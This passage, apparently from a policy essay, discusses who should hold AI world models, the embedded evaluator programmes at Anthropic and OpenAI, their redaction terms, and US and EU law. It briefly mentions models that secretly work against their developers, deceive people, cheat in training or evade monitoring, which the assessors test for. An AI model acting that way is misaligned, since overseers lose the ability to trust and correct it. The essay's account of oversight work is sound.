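The law firm Bristows similarly argues that if a company cites simulated tests as evidence that a system is safe, people may examine the simulation as well as the system's behaviour. They could ask what assumptions the simulation relies on, which unusual cases the company tested and whether an independent reviewer could check the results. Stanford Law School adds that the companies involved should agree before deployment on who will give access for testing, keep the evidence, announce updates and have the power to suspend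 the system. Otherwise, after an accident, the maker of the world model, the developer of the agent and the clinic could each blame the others.

This leaves open how accurate a world model has to be. Bariach, in *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, argues that deciding what is "good enough" and which parts of the world are worth modelling is as much an ethical question as a technical one. AI systems tend to lose rare events first, such as a child running into traffic, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. A clinic might reject a model that is right about 98% of patients if most of the other 2% have no permanent address. Bariach also warns against too much caution, since delay has downsides too, and suggests starting from the self-driving industry's methods.

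### Who should hold a world model

When a model represents a particular person, that person's interests matter a great deal in deciding who should hold it. The questions are more practical for a model of a road network, a factory or a booking system.

| Holder | Who can inspect the model | Main danger | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its staff, and outsiders it admits | It hides faults or makes customers dependent | Customers and investors |
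| Organisation that uses it | Its staff, and inspectors it hires | It uses the model in conditions nobody has tested | The organisation |
| State | Public agencies, and outsiders with a legal right | Surveillance and military use | Taxpayers |
| Non-profit | Its staff, and outsiders it admits | Theft, or pressure from funders | Donors and governments |
| Everyone, through open release | Anyone with the skill and computing power | Misuse that nobody can stop or recall | The developer or a funder, then each user |

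A developer can correct a fault for every customer at once, and it has a strong interest in keeping a valuable model secure. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It gives selected evaluators deep access instead. Wald objects that the public then depends on what a private company allows it to see. A developer also has a financial reason to delay bad news about its product.

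Stanford Law School makes the best case for having the organisation that uses the model hold and test it. That organisation has to understand the whole system well enough to judge whether its risks are acceptable, and can't use a complicated supply chain as an excuse. A large hospital group could employ people to do this, but a small clinic could not. Zhang and colleagues doubt that even a public agency could always tell a robust system from one that works only under conditions the vendor chose.

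Wald wants public simulators and data, which would give small companies and inspectors a common standard for comparison, but none of these writers advocates state ownership of every world model. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model connected to a city's sensors could continuously track who is where. If a police force held such a model, someone outside the force would have to audit how officers used it.

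A non-profit such as Bengio's LawZero has no shareholders to please. But it doesn't run factories or hospitals, so it has to ask others for records of actions and their results. Also, few donors can afford to fund large-scale training.

Open release gives outsiders the most power to check a model. Researchers could run the probes and retraining tests they can't run on closed models, and a vendor couldn't change the model without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues want public funding to sustain open weights, training methods and test tools as common reference points. The strongest objection concerns national security. Tran expects a capable general simulator could help weaker states develop advanced weapons with less physical testing and help attackers learn how to cause specific damage to industrial equipment. Zegart told Stanford HAI that non-state groups could also use such models to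 rehearse attacks.

The strength of this objection depends on the model. A simulated booking system is of little use to an army, and publishing it would let every clinic's inspector find its mistakes. Publishing a detailed model of a chemical plant's controls would be dangerous, and most of the people who need to check it work for the plant or its regulator. A developer or a non-profit could hold such a model, as long as inspectors whom the holder can't dismiss have a right to examine it.

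### METR's staff inside Anthropic

AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and these evaluators are the closest thing to such inspectors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough. A model may cause harm while the company is using it internally, and the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures.

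In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work under these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use the company's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic can't veto the team's publications, though it can require the team to redact certain sensitive information.

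Those redactions can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

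The access did produce a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This shows that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic, though readers can't check most of the evidence for either side.

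Before the team started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Donations fund METR, though AI companies have given it free access to their models. The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

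### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The table combines the published terms with those that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

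| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by trial and error; later, its monitoring | Saved versions of the model and records of the run | Its own findings, subject to OpenAI's general terms |
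| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, their written reasoning and past transcripts | One report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Researchers placed in the company, using Goodfire's tools | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

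Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the evaluators' right to explain the limits of their work an essential part of the agreement. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluators can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they can disclose that it declined.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. The pilots are partly independent by Zhang and colleagues' standard. METR sets its own priorities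 within the training run that it and OpenAI agreed on, while Transluce starts with a selection of OpenAI's existing tests.

### What the embedded assessors don't test

None of these agreements is meant to test whether a model correctly predicts the effects of its actions. The assessors look mainly for models that deceive people, cheat in training or evade monitoring, and METR's work at Anthropic has so far concerned the speed of AI research. An assistant that mistakenly treats the clinic's phone list as up to date could pass all of these assessments and still cause a patient to miss an infusion.

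The same access would allow some tests of prediction. Transluce will see many transcripts of past runs. Where an agent wrote down what it expected a command to do, an assessor could compare that with the result in the next line and count how often the agent was wrong about commands that delete something. Goodfire's tools could help determine whether a model represents the risk at all.

An assessor inside the developer lacks the most important evidence about an agent's effects on people. OpenAI's transcripts may show that an agent sent a text message, but only the clinic can find out whether the patient came. An audit of the model's predictions about such effects would need the developer's records of those predictions and the clinic's records of what happened. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, writes in EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests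 as well as access. A clinic's inspector should be able to repeat a test after every update, which is hard if the method exists only in a confidential annex.

### What the law requires now

In the United States, Tran finds parts of the necessary rules in several places, but none that covers world models as such. NIST's guidance on generative AI covers privacy, information security and suppliers, but it is voluntary and meant mainly for language models. A Defense Department manual requires tests of military AI systems, including under hostile conditions, but doesn't require validation of the simulated world in which a system trained. Aviation, medical-device and nuclear regulators each cover some uses.

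The clinic's assistant would probably fall outside all of these. Since 2016, US law has excluded software that handles a health facility's appointment schedules from the definition of a medical device. Congress wrote that exclusion for programs that record bookings. An agent that decides which infusion can wait is arguably closer to practicing medicine, but no rule clearly defines when scheduling counts as medicine.

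The embedded assessments are voluntary too. Anthropic and other companies pledged in a White House accord to work with independent evaluators, but that pledge gives evaluators no legal right to enter.

Europe already requires evidence about simulators for self-driving cars, but not for most other uses. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, report that the EU has postponed meaningful enforcement of its AI Act to 2027 and 2028 and has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. They overlook a law on defective products, which covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under that law, a patient whose health is harmed by a faulty assistant can seek compensation from its maker, and a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The patient's claim is much more likely to succeed if someone has kept a record of what the assistant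 predicted before it moved the infusion.
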